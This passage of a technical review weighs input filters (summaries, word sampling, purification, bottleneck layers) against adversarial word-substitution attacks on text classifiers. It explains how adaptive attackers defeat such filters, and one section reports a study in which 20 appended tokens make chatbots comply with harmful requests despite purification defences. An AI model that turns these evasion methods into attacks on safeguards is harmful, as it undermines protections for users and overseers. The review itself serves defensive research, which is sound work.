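Blanking out a suspicious word also discards whatever that word contributed to the label. Information theory sets a limit on how much any filter can preserve. The mutual information between a text X and its label Y measures how far reading the text reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty before reading, in bits, and H(Y | X) is what remains afterwards. With two equally common labels, H(Y) is one bit. If an ideal reader still had 0.2 bits of uncertainty after reading a typical review, the text would carry 0.8 bits about the label. According to the data-processing inequality, no filter R can raise that figure:

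I(Y; R(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

This holds for any filter that works from the text alone, whether it deletes words at random or uses a language model to write a summary. A language model's training may help it interpret a review, but the review is still its only evidence of what this reviewer thought. An exception is a model that saw the same review and its rating during training, which can happen with public test sets. The two sides are equal only if an ideal reader would learn nothing more about the label from the discarded words. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019) point out in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* that lost information matters for accuracy because low remaining uncertainty about the label guarantees that the best possible guess is rarely wrong.

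### Why accuracy can rise anyway

Real classifiers are not ideal readers. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the difference with encrypted messages. An intercepted message may contain an opponent's whole plan, but it is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. The paper therefore measures information relative to a family of models V:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

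The usable information in a text X about its label Y depends on the family of models V that uses it, such as all the classifiers that training BERT can produce. It equals H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X), where H_V(Y) is the uncertainty about the label left for the best model in the family without the text, and H_V(Y | X) is the uncertainty left for the best model with it. According to *Data Checklist* (2024), transforming a text can make it more useful to a given family of models without adding any information, just as decrypting a message makes its contents usable.

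A word-level attack does the reverse. For a single text, usable information is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probability the classifier gives the correct label with the text and the probability it gives that label without it. If the probability without the text is 0.5, the original film review from earlier sections, with a probability of 0.92, carried 0.88 usable bits, and the attacked version, with a probability of 0.47, carries −0.09. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative value means the model would do better by ignoring the input. A human reader can still find the praise, so a filter that rewords the review may make that praise usable to the classifier again.

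A filter can raise a classifier's accuracy on unaltered text by rewording an awkward sentence or dropping a distracting one. In *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?* (2024), paraphrases by GPT-4 slightly increased a sentiment classifier's accuracy. Such changes can correct the classifier's mistakes, but they can't help with texts that would leave even an ideal reader unsure.

### One mixed review, cut two ways

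Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a hotel guest would come back. This invented review has thirty words, and the answer is no:

> The hotel is beautiful and the staff were kind. Breakfast was probably the best we have had. But the room was not clean, and I would not stay here again.

| Filter | What the classifier might receive |
|---|---|
| One-sentence summary | A beautiful hotel with kind staff and an excellent breakfast, though the room could have been cleaner. |
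| Random sample of 30% of the words | hotel beautiful staff were best had room clean stay |

The summary mentions nearly every subject in the review, but it drops the hedge "probably", softens "not clean" to a mild reservation, and omits the guest's refusal to return, which is the only direct evidence for the label. Someone who read only the summary would probably guess that the guest would come back. An extractive summariser would do well only if it copied the last of the review's three sentences.

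The word sample has lost "but" and both uses of "not", so "clean" and "stay" look like praise. This sample is typical. When nine of the thirty words survive, "clean" appears without the "not" before it in 22% of samples and with it in 8%. About 48% of samples contain neither "not". Voting over many samples doesn't correct this, because most samples that include "clean" omit the "not" before it.

A single abusive sentence in a long post is even easier to lose, because random sampling followed by a majority vote can suppress a decisive sentence in the same way as an attacker's word. If a filter randomly keeps six of twenty sentences, the abusive one appears in 30% of samples. Even if the classifier recognises it every time it appears, a majority vote over 100 samples will almost never flag the post.

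Summaries can also drop a minority opinion without scoring badly on common quality checks. *LFOSum* (2024), a study of summarising large numbers of reviews, checks the sentiment of each summary sentence against the most frequent sentiment about the same feature in the source. A second check tests whether the reviews support the stated opinion. If eight reviewers praised a hotel's rooms and two found mould, "the rooms are good" would pass both checks even if the summary never mentioned the mould.

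### Evidence in many places or in one

Either version of the hotel review could still be classified as travel, because words that indicate a topic usually recur throughout a text. Recent measurements mostly suggest that topics can still be identified after heavy cuts. *Beyond Token Limits* (2025) trained a model for long documents to recognise policy topics, cutting the texts after 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). The choice of limit made no significant difference. But about 83% of the texts had fewer than 2,048 tokens, so many may have lost little or nothing even at the shorter limits.

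*Efficient Zero-Shot Long Document Classification by Reducing Context Through Sentence Ranking* (2025) cut long Marathi documents to a few sentences. The classifier was 80.31% accurate on the full texts, 79.84% on five selected sentences and 78.40% on three. The selection method favoured sentences with words that are frequent in the document but rare elsewhere, and it gave better results than taking the first, last or random sentences. However, the classifier was trained on short texts, so the full documents were unlike its training data. A classifier trained on long documents might have lost more accuracy when the texts were shortened.

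Very short summaries can also lose topics. *Investigating the Impact of Text Summarization on Topic Modeling* (2024) used software that groups documents by subject without labels. Groups made from long summaries were about as coherent as those made from full texts, but groups made from short summaries were less coherent, possibly because the short summaries squeezed several separate ideas into a few words.

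In *Efficient Solutions For An Intriguing Failure of LLMs*, Hosseini, Castro and colleagues (2024) compared ways of shortening text for sentiment and topic classification. They gave five language models either a long text or seven sentences from it. For sentiment, the models predicted video game scores, to the nearest ten out of a hundred, from GameSpot reviews averaging 2,120 tokens. For topics, they sorted BBC articles into five categories and 20 Newsgroups documents into twenty. The table gives accuracy averaged over the models.

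| Input | GameSpot | BBC News | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 36.0% | 54.0% | 35.2% |
| First seven sentences | 41.2% | 64.5% | 39.1% |
| Last seven sentences | 50.7% | 57.9% | 39.1% |
| Seven random sentences | 50.0% | 57.6% | 37.6% |
| Extractive summary | 48.2% | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Extractive summary with varied wording | 54.0% | 60.9% | 39.5% |

Shortening the texts improved accuracy in every case, which was possible only because the models used the full texts badly. On GameSpot, adding the summary to the full text raised accuracy to 38.2%, compared with 48.2% for the summary alone. Removing the other sentences therefore helped the models more than repeating the important ones.

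The best part to keep depended on the kind of text. News articles usually open with their main point, and keeping the first sentences worked best on BBC News. On GameSpot, keeping the last sentences worked much better than keeping the first, presumably because reviewers tend to end with a verdict. The models were Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo and small versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, all from early 2024 or before. An accuracy of 54% on five broad news topics is very low, and a model that reads long texts well would gain much less from shortening them.

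Shortening a text can remove all the evidence for an answer when that evidence is in one place. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, tested Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. By default, Laya reads at most 512 tokens, including the question, and drops the end of anything longer. Khan and T placed among unrelated filler a short passage that determined the answer. When the passage was wholly beyond the limit, accuracy was 26.4%, about the same as guessing (27.0%).

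Filler also lowered accuracy when the model could still read the passage, from 60.5% with the passage at the very start to 38.4% with 100 tokens of office notices in front of it. Filtering out the notices might therefore recover about 20 points, but a filter that removed the passage would leave the model guessing. Running the model on successive 312-token stretches avoided having to choose what to remove and raised accuracy by 11.9 points over the default, but it took six to eleven runs per text. This approach would suit searching for one abusive sentence in a long post. The study used artificial documents labelled by language models, so its figures may not apply to real texts.

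### Why a confident answer doesn't prove that the meaning survived

A company might check a filter by testing whether the classifier gives the same label with the same confidence before and after the text is shortened. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) shows why this test is unreliable. Its method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the word that matters least to the model's confidence, measuring the remaining words again after each removal, for as long as the model's prediction stays the same.

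One method shortened the input to models that answer questions about a paragraph, answer questions about a picture, or judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. It cut only the question or the second sentence, often to just one or two words. One model correctly answered a question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on. It gave the same answer when the question was reduced to the single word "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

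People did much worse on the tasks when they were given shortened texts. On questions about a paragraph, their score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 80.6 to 31.7. On questions about pictures, their accuracy fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. When other volunteers compared the shortened texts with random words from the same originals, they showed little consistent preference for either.

Removing even one word can lose information that a reader needs. In one example, a paragraph described where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised, and the question asked where the Broncos practised. Of the words in the question, "Broncos" mattered least to the model's prediction. Removing it hardly changed the model's answer or confidence, but nobody could then tell which team the question meant. A filter that ranks words by their importance to the classifier could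 also remove words that readers need.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence for models giving the same answer after most of a text is removed, since ordinary training doesn't teach them to be uncertain about fragments. Training the models to be less certain about shortened texts barely changed their accuracy on ordinary texts. After this training, input reduction, which removes words as long as the answer stays the same, left an average of 4.97 words of a question about a paragraph, up from 2.27. Because this method searches for cuts that preserve the answer, most cuts by a real filter would be less misleading. The models also predate BERT, so newer ones may behave differently.

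A model's confidence may not show that the decisive passage is missing. Khan and T found this weakness in a current model, Laya, without searching for it. Laya's average confidence was 0.57 whether or not it could read the passage. A version with extra training on long documents did much better when it could read the passage. When it could not, it still answered 59% of the questions with at least 0.9 confidence, and 65% of those answers were wrong. A safer check is to have people label the shortened texts and compare their labels with those of the originals.

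### Compressing inside the model

An input filter has to keep or drop "superb" before the classifier has read the sentence. A neural network can instead read the whole text and compress its internal representation, a list of numbers Z. In principle, Z could drop the difference between "superb" and "terrific" but keep the praise that both express, which would provide stability and fidelity together. The information bottleneck trains a network to choose Z so as to

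maximise I(Z; Y) − β I(Z; X)

The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalises all information that Z retains about the text. When β is zero, the network has no incentive to compress. As β rises, a detail must contribute more information about the label to be worth keeping. Z can never carry more information about the label than it retains about the text, so once β exceeds 1, the best solution is a Z that retains nothing.

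*Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) puts such a layer between BERT's output and the classifier. The layer turns each text into a range of possible values for Z and draws one at random. Training uses the same objective as the VIB selector, but the β penalty applies to BERT's internal representation of the text instead of to a choice of words.

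The team then attacked the trained model directly, changing at most 15% of the words. Under TextFooler, accuracy rose from 9.1% to 68.6% on AG News, from 0.8% to 52.2% on IMDB and from 25.3% to 37.6% on SST-2. Accuracy on unaltered text stayed within 0.3 points of ordinary BERT's. Without the limit on changed words, accuracy under attack on SST-2 was 21.1%, compared with 5.6% for BERT.

Raising β first improved accuracy under attack and then reduced it. At β = 5, the representations of positive and negative sentences moved close together, and at β = 10, clean accuracy also fell sharply. In the formula, any β above 1 would leave Z empty, so these values can't be on the same scale. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong compression also removes robust features, which are evidence for the label that an attacker can't easily change.

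Compression doesn't guarantee robustness. If Z recorded only whether the word "superb" occurs, it would hold at most one bit, but replacing that one word with a synonym would still change it. Pensia and colleagues point out that the formula ignores how easy it is to change the input, and they add a separate penalty for features that respond strongly to small changes. *Exploring Causal Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Defense* makes the related criticism that bottleneck defences often rely on features that merely happen to occur with a label.

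### Separating features instead of discarding them

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Text Defense*, argue that plain compression inevitably loses some robust features. Their method, DisIB, removes the penalty on size and gives the network two representations, R and N. R must predict the label, while N combined with the label must be enough to reconstruct a rough average of the text's word embeddings. A further network penalises overlap between R and N, so that details irrelevant to the label should end up in N. After training, the classifier uses only R. Zhao and Mao (2022), in *Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Perspective for Adversarial Robustness*, had already proposed separating features in a similar way.

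The next table compares BERT, the plain bottleneck and DisIB under TextFooler, with clean accuracy first in each cell and accuracy under attack second.

| Dataset | BERT | Plain bottleneck | DisIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.8% / 18.0% | 95.1% / 70.8% | 94.5% / 78.0% |
| SST-2 | 91.6% / 5.6% | 91.5% / 24.2% | 91.2% / 29.1% |
| MR | 83.9% / 8.7% | 84.2% / 20.6% | 84.2% / 31.4% |
| IMDB | 92.2% / 1.2% | 93.8% / 57.4% | 93.5% / 71.6% |

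The DisIB paper reports gains of 3.8 to 20.7 points over six baselines, but some of its full results fall below that range. The largest gain is against DeepWordBug's misspellings on MR. Against PWWS, DisIB beat the best baseline by only 2.2 points on AG News, and on IMDB it scored 46.8%, below the plain bottleneck's 53.2%.

It is also unclear how much of DisIB's advantage comes from saving robust features. The plain bottleneck matched or beat DisIB's clean accuracy on all four datasets, so whatever it lost didn't matter for ordinary texts. On SST-2, removing N and everything connected with it lowered DisIB's accuracy under TextFooler only from 29.3% to 27.4%, still above the plain bottleneck's 24.2%. More than half of DisIB's lead on that dataset therefore seems to come from other differences between the two networks.

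### Removing the strongest direction

PURE compresses by a fixed rule that makes no use of the label. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, start from BERT's final output, which contains one list of numbers for each token. If these lists are points in space, the first principal component v₁ is, roughly, the direction in which the points of a given text spread out most. PURE removes that direction from every token:

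X ← X − (X v₁) v₁ᵀ

PURE represents the whole text as a table of numbers, X, with one row per token. Compression normally discards the weakest directions in such a table and keeps the strongest. PURE instead discards the strongest direction, because very common words tend to line up with it and the team suspects that attackers exploit this predictable pattern. A weighting step then combines the tokens into one representation, and the whole model goes through ordinary training.

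On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler attack rose from 6.3% to 30.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. On a set of customer reviews, accuracy under attack rose from 4.0% to 37.2%, while clean accuracy fell by 3.5 points. The team attributes the drop in clean accuracy to the loss of useful evidence in the removed direction.

Removing the direction does little by itself. On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler was 10.3% with that step alone, 16.1% with the weighting step alone, and 30.4% with the full method. The full method finds the direction with a fast, partly random calculation, and accuracy fell to 24.5% when an exact calculation was used instead. The randomness may make the model more robust, or it may only make the important words harder for TextFooler to find.

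PURE was less effective on Qwen2.5, a newer language model. Removing one direction raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack only from 5.7% to 9.1%. Removing three raised it to 13.2%, with clean accuracy at 91.2%. Removing five raised accuracy under attack by only another half a percentage point and cut clean accuracy to 87.6%. All the models in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, far fewer than today's large language models.

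## Does the protection hold against an attacker who knows about it?

Wang and colleagues, who developed PURE, acknowledge that an attacker who knew how it worked might bypass it, and they call testing this a critical next step. Much of the evidence for input filters doesn't address this risk either, because it comes from tests with fixed attacks.

### Why a fixed attack test can flatter a filter

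TextFooler chose "terrific" and "stirring" for the film review because of their effect on the classifier f. The deployed system is f(R(x)), and the search ignored R. Suppose R is a summariser, and the classifier gives the summary of the attacked review a probability of 0.71 for "positive". A fixed-attack test counts this review as saved. But an attacker who can query the whole system sees the 0.71, learns that two changes aren't enough, and tries a third.

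TextFooler needs no redesign for this. It still deletes each word in turn, but now sends the result through the filter as well:

I(w) = f(R(x))_y − f(R(x without w))_y

It tests substitutes in the same way. An informed attacker can also still submit the old text, so the best attack on the whole system is at least as strong as the fixed one:

min over x′ of f(R(x′))_y ≤ f(R(x′_fixed))_y

A fixed attack test therefore gives only an upper limit on accuracy against an informed attacker.

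Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, ran both kinds of test on a BERT classifier for SST-2. None of their four filters shortens the text, but one is back-translation, which Jiang and colleagues also use. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Filter | TextFooler, fixed | TextFooler, whole system | BERT-Attack, fixed | BERT-Attack, whole system |
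|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 36.2% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Back-translation | 76.6% | 36.0% | 54.1% | 8.5% |
| Random synonyms | 59.6% | 74.5% | 35.2% | 68.5% |
| Random adverbs added | 54.9% | 71.0% | 43.7% | 61.0% |
| Random words replaced by a language model | 57.2% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 59.5% |

Back-translation was the best filter in tests on fixed texts but gave no protection when the same attacks ran on the whole system. The team explains that the translator is another neural network, which the attack can exploit just as it exploits the classifier. A translator also usually gives the same output for the same input, so the attacker probably received consistent scores to guide the attack. Jiang and colleagues tested their GPT-4o rewrites only on fixed texts, so that defence could also fail when the whole system is attacked.

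The three random filters had higher accuracy under attacks on the whole system than in the fixed tests, but only because their random scores disrupted TextFooler's search. Their real robustness is lower, since the fixed TextFooler texts already reduce accuracy with random synonyms to 59.6%.

### What the attacker knows and can do

Whether a filter works depends on what the attacker knows, how many queries the attacker can make, and whether the system scores the finished text again.

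| Attacker | Knows | Queries | Final scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the filter | The classifier | Unlimited, on an undefended copy | The defended system scores the text once |
| Has a private copy | The classifier and the filter, but not the website's random draws | Unlimited, on the private copy | The website makes a fresh draw |
| Queries the live system | Only the labels or probabilities it returns | As many as the website allows | Often none, because the website accepts a text as soon as one query succeeds |
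| Has full knowledge | All the internal details of the filter and the classifier, but not future draws | Unlimited | The evaluator makes many fresh draws |

Sample Shielding's two results, 18% on the attacker's private copy and 80% on the website, differ only in the final scoring.

Keeping the filter secret doesn't reliably protect against attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that attackers can often estimate the preprocessing steps, because few choices are common. An approximate guess may also be enough. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that image attacks built against one purifier, a model that cleans up its input, also worked against other purifiers of the same family. Two summarisers might also share weaknesses, although the experiments covered only images.

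### The precedent from images

Researchers had the same argument over image classifiers in 2017 and 2018. An attack on an image makes faint changes to many pixels. JPEG compression discards fine detail, so it seemed a natural way to remove these changes. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested JPEG compression and other filters, including one that rebuilds a picture from patches of unattacked pictures. Their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks when the attacker had partial knowledge and 90% when the attacker had less. They credited its strength to randomness and to the lack of a gradient the attacker could use.

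Feature squeezing, another early filter, reduces the number of colours in an image or smooths neighbouring pixels. It stopped 84% to 100% of attacks that weren't designed to get past it. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) checked after each step of their search whether the version with fewer colours still fooled the classifier. This attack succeeded on 99% to 100% of the handwritten digits they tried. It always succeeded on small colour photographs, but the average change to the image had to be about four times as large as without the filter, which was still too small to notice. Smoothing didn't force the attacker to make larger changes.

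Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to approximate the missing gradient. JPEG compression rounds numbers off, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output, leaving the attacker no gradient to follow. Because a compressed picture looks almost the same as the original, they ran each picture through the filter, then computed the gradient as if the filter had changed nothing. For random filters, they averaged the gradient over many draws. These two methods cut the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' strongest defence to 0%.

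Athalye and colleagues also attacked a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers had called an attack over many random draws "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy under their own strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0% as well. Of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference, seven relied on hiding the gradient. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

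*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) supports this result with tests of filters for AI agents that view web pages as images. An attack that took the filter into account cut accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added random noise. The test used only 60 pages, but both drops are much larger than the margin of error.

### Which parts of the lesson apply to text

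Text attacks don't need the gradient trick. TextFooler, for example, works by trial and error, so the lack of a gradient doesn't protect a filter such as a summariser or a rule that deletes rare words. The trick would also work badly on many text filters, because it assumes that the filter's output is close to its input. This is true of a JPEG-compressed image but not of a one-sentence summary or a random sample of 30% of the words.

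Text limits the attacker in ways that images don't, because a word has only a few acceptable near-synonyms and a reader can see every change. For some texts, there may be no combination of acceptable synonyms that gets past both the filter and the classifier, so an adaptive attack might not reduce accuracy to zero.

Combining several weak filters does not necessarily produce a strong defence, for text or for images. *Shield* (2018), which uses JPEG compression as a defence, recommends using it alongside other techniques. Earlier work by He and colleagues had found that a detector combining two kinds of squeezing was not much harder to fool than the better of the two alone. A vote among the labels given to a paraphrase, a summary and a back-translation could have the same weakness if one set of word changes causes all three to be misclassified.

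### Testing a filter that gives different outputs each time

With a random filter, the same altered text may fool the system on one run and fail on the next. It is therefore useful to know r, the chance that the text fools the system on a new run. If the system takes a vote over several samples, one run means the whole vote. An evaluator can estimate r by running the finished text through the system many times. If the text succeeds in 20 runs out of 100, r is probably between 13% and 29%.

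| r | Fools one draw | Fools ten draws in a row | Fools at least one draw in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | about 1 in 10 million | 89% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% | almost certain |

A single draw is therefore weak evidence that either the attack or the defence works. An attack that stops at its first success may have found only a text with r = 0.2, as happened on the private copy of Sample Shielding. A single correct label is also weak evidence for the defence, because a text with r = 0.5 fails to fool the classifier half the time.

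Athalye and colleagues also counted an attack on a random defence as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. That makes a successful attack very convincing, but it would be a generous way to measure a defence, since a text with r = 0.95 would still count as defended 40% of the time. *Stochastic Security* (2020) recommends judging a random defence by its average output instead:

F(x) = E[f(R(x))]

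Here E means the average over all possible draws. An evaluator has to use enough draws to approximate E closely before declaring that an attack has worked. Many earlier tests used only 10 to 30.

The last column of the table matters most if a website publishes a post as soon as one attempt passes. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) that a defence that labels a text correctly with probability p on each run survives N independent attempts with probability only p^N. Someone who resubmits a text with r = 0.2 ten times will probably get it through. A defence that used the same random draw every time would give the same answer to all ten attempts.

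Lucas and colleagues also tested how much protection the randomness itself provides. They took a defence that adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, and made it use the same noise every time. Accuracy under attack was 67% with fixed noise and 88% with random noise. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%. Most of the protection therefore came from the cleaning step. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly concludes that defences not designed around randomness rarely benefit from adding it.

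Fixing the draw would make Sample Shielding as easy to fool as the attacker's private copy. A website could partly avoid this by choosing the samples with a secret key, so that the same text always got the same draw but nobody outside could predict it. The attacker could still get a new draw by adding a comma. A vote over many samples is a better remedy because it brings r close to 0 or 1 for most texts, so repeated attempts would gain the attacker little.

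An attacker can also average out the randomness during the search. Wang, Bao and colleagues tested this against a defence that replaces random words with synonyms in texts that a detector has flagged. Their attack scored five random versions of every trial text and used the mean score. Averaging lowered accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 72.3% to 65.8% on SST-2 and from 89.2% to 87.3% on IMDB. They conclude that averaging helps much less with text than with images, because it doesn't give a text attack a direction to search in and only filters out changes that work by chance.

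Five versions are very few, though. Suppose deleting a word lowers the average score by 0.04, and scores typically vary by 0.1 from version to version. With five versions on each side of the comparison, the typical error is 0.06, which is larger than the difference the attacker is trying to detect. Reducing the error to 0.02 takes about 50 versions. The small drop may therefore reflect a weak attack. The earlier experiment with randomly masked words also suggests that averaging over more versions would do more damage.

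### The filter as a second target

An attacker can also exploit summarisers' heavy reliance on a document's opening sentences, which they learn from texts that usually put the important information first. Thota and Nilizadeh (2024) found in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* that small changes to those sentences, including replacing words with synonyms, can make a summariser leave them out. They studied summaries of several documents at once and did not pass the summaries to a classifier. Position would matter little for a one-sentence review, but more for long articles and posts, where a summariser has the most to cut.

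To catch such failures, an evaluator should record the filter's output as well as the final label. When the label is wrong, that output helps show whether the filter left out the evidence or the classifier misjudged a faithful summary.

### Worst-case tests of text purification

Text purification is meant to remove an attack by slightly damaging the input and then restoring it. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) traces the idea to a method that masks some words and has a language model fill them in, as MaskPure does. Newer versions use diffusion models, which are trained to restore data from random noise.

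Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested this kind of defence on chatbots rather than classifiers, against a much stronger attacker than TextFooler. The attacker added 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request to make the chatbot comply, so this was an insertion attack, not a word-level one. The attacker chose the tokens to work against either the undefended chatbot (a fixed attack) or the whole defended system. The table shows how often each chatbot still refused, over 50 requests.

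| Defence | Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting improbable text | Fixed | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| | Whole system | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Replacing random tokens, then restoring | Fixed | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| | Whole system | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Masking random tokens, then restoring | Fixed | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| | Whole system | 86% | 88% | 80% |

The filter that rejects improbable text uses no randomness, and it failed completely. Three other defences, which neither use randomness nor filter the input, fell to between 0% and 2%. On Llama-3 with this filter, a shorter version of the attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when it searched against the whole system and 8.0% when it searched against the chatbot alone. The attack also worked better without gradients, which confirms that a lack of gradients is no protection for text.

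Random purification looks far stronger, but Chen and colleagues call these figures a loose upper bound on robustness. They expect a filter's true robustness to be low, because twenty tokens are enough to change what a request means. They think the randomness stopped their search from finding attacks that exist. The refusal rates are also approximate, because the team measured them by counting replies that contained phrases from a fixed list.

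They therefore also calculated certificates for a detector that decides whether a request is harmful. With GPT-4o as the detector and random replacement of tokens, the average guarantee covered 2.02 changed tokens per request. That is close to the limit for such short requests, because they estimated that about three changes would typically remove the harmful meaning. But the detector flags a request if its average score over the randomly altered copies exceeds 0.0046%. In a check of six settings, raising that threshold to 10% reduced the average guarantee to zero. A majority vote, the usual rule for classifying reviews or news, corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Each certificate also required a million randomly altered copies.

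### Do real attackers have enough queries?

Defenders can reply that nobody outside a laboratory has that much freedom. A website can limit the number of queries per account, return only the label, and block users who send hundreds of nearly identical texts. Chen and colleagues partly agree, saying that the defences they broke may still be useful because practical attackers usually know less than theirs did.

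Random filters make query limits more effective. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes random preprocessing as a way to make the score an attacker observes differ from the true one. TextFooler needs about 1,134 queries for an IMDB review, and repeating each query 50 times to average out the noise would raise that to roughly 57,000, which most websites would notice. Athalye and colleagues object to counting extra queries as robustness, since an attack that takes ten times as long still succeeds. For a company that wants to stop spam, the extra queries do matter, but they have to cost the spammer more than the attack earns, and a spammer can reuse one successful text many times.

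Query limits protect less well against attackers who prepare in advance. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, built a dictionary of harmful word substitutions from earlier data and used it to attack sentiment classifiers. Their attack succeeded 99.70% of the time with an average of 27.49 queries per text, over 30% fewer than the closest competing method. A random filter would presumably increase the number of queries needed, but an attacker could spread a few dozen queries across several accounts. An attacker with a private copy of the system doesn't need to query the website until the text is ready.

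## How much ordinary accuracy is given up for how much robustness?

An input filter changes the texts of ordinary users as well as attackers, whereas query limits mainly affect attackers. The filter usually causes some extra errors on ordinary texts and prevents errors only when somebody attacks, so whether it raises overall accuracy depends on how common attacks are.

Let q be the share of incoming texts that an attacker has altered. Suppose a filter lowers clean accuracy by L percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by G points. The change in overall accuracy is

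qG − (1 − q)L

which is positive when

q > L / (L + G)

The right-hand side is the break-even share. The table gives this share for Sample Shielding, calculated from Rusert and Srinivasan's results for BERT with word sampling against TextFooler.

| Test | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | L | G | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack | IMDB | 91.3% → 86.8% | 1.0% → 74.4% | 4.5 | 73.4 | 6% |
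| Fixed attack | AG News | 99.6% → 94.5% | 18.7% → 75.5% | 5.1 | 56.8 | 8% |
| Attack on a private shielded copy | IMDB | 90% → 81% | 1% → 18% | 9 | 17 | 35% |
| Attack on a private shielded copy | AG News | 99% → 88% | 20% → 48% | 11 | 28 | 28% |
| Same attack, scored again with new samples | IMDB | 90% → 85% | 1% → 80% | 5 | 79 | 6% |
| Same attack, scored again with new samples | AG News | 99% → 88% | 20% → 81% | 11 | 61 | 15% |

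If attackers had altered 58 of every 1,000 IMDB reviews, the fixed-test figures imply that the filter would lead to about 43 more of those being classified correctly, and about 42 fewer of the other 942. If attackers can fool the shielded system as they fooled the private copy, the filter improves overall accuracy only when they have altered more than about a third of all texts, which is more than most review sites would expect.

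The last four rows come from tests on only 100 texts each, so their break-even shares are rough. Shielded BERT scored 85% on unattacked IMDB reviews in one test and 81% in another with the same settings. Using the higher score would cut L from 9 to 5 and the break-even share from 35% to 23%. BERT's 99.6% on AG News is also about five points above what other studies report. If the test texts were unusually easy for BERT, filtering could correct few errors but could cause many, so L may be too high.

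If a filter does not raise accuracy under attack (G is zero or negative), it is not worth using, however common attacks are. On hotel reviews, the VIB rationale model lost 5.5 points on ordinary texts and 20 under attack. Back-translation also gained nothing when Wang, Bao and colleagues attacked the whole system.

### Unequal errors and attackers who react

The rule treats all errors as equally bad. If one error on an attacked text does as much harm as w errors on ordinary texts, the break-even share becomes L / (L + wG). With w = 10, the share for the private copy on IMDB falls from 35% to 5%. A mail provider might consider losing a genuine message ten times worse than letting spam through. In that case w = 0.1, and the share from the fixed test rises from 6% to 38%.

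The rule also assumes that the share of attacked texts stays the same after the defence goes in. Write q₀ for the share without the filter and q₁ for the share with it. On the private copy of the IMDB system, attacks cut accuracy by 89 points without the filter and by 63 with it, so the filter helps when

89q₀ − 63q₁ > 9

The filter would be worth using once q₀ exceeded about 10% if it deterred every attacker. But it could never be worth using if attackers made up for their failures by doubling the share of altered texts, because 2 × 63 is more than 89. Attackers might also switch to a method that the filter handles less well, which would reduce G.

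### Why the studies cannot be ranked

The next table gives one result for each of the main input filters. A dash means the row has no undefended clean accuracy and therefore no value for L.

| Filter | Data, classifier and attack | Clean: before → after | Under attack: before → after | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample Shielding | AG News, BERT, TextFooler | 99.6% → 94.5% | 18.7% → 75.5% | Fixed |
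| RanMASK, 90% masked | AG News, RoBERTa, TextFooler | – → 91.1% | 15.8% → 55.1% | Whole system |
| MaskPure, averaged scores | AG News, BERT, TextFooler | – → 95.6% | 16.5% → 53.5% | Whole system |
| GPT-4o vote | AG News, RoBERTa, TextFooler | 94.6% → 92.4% | 17.3% → 86.3% | Fixed |
| VIB rationale model | FEVER, BERT, inserted sentence | 90.7% → 87.8% | 77.9% → 82.6% | Fixed |
| DISP | SST-2, BERT, character and word changes | 92.3% → 92.3% | 65.6% → 77.8% | Fixed |
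| FGWS | SST-2, RoBERTa, PWWS | 1.8 points lower | 57.4% → 78.2% | Fixed |
| Dual Masking | AG News, BERT, TextFooler | 92.8% → 92.8% | 19.1% → 82.3% | Probably fixed |

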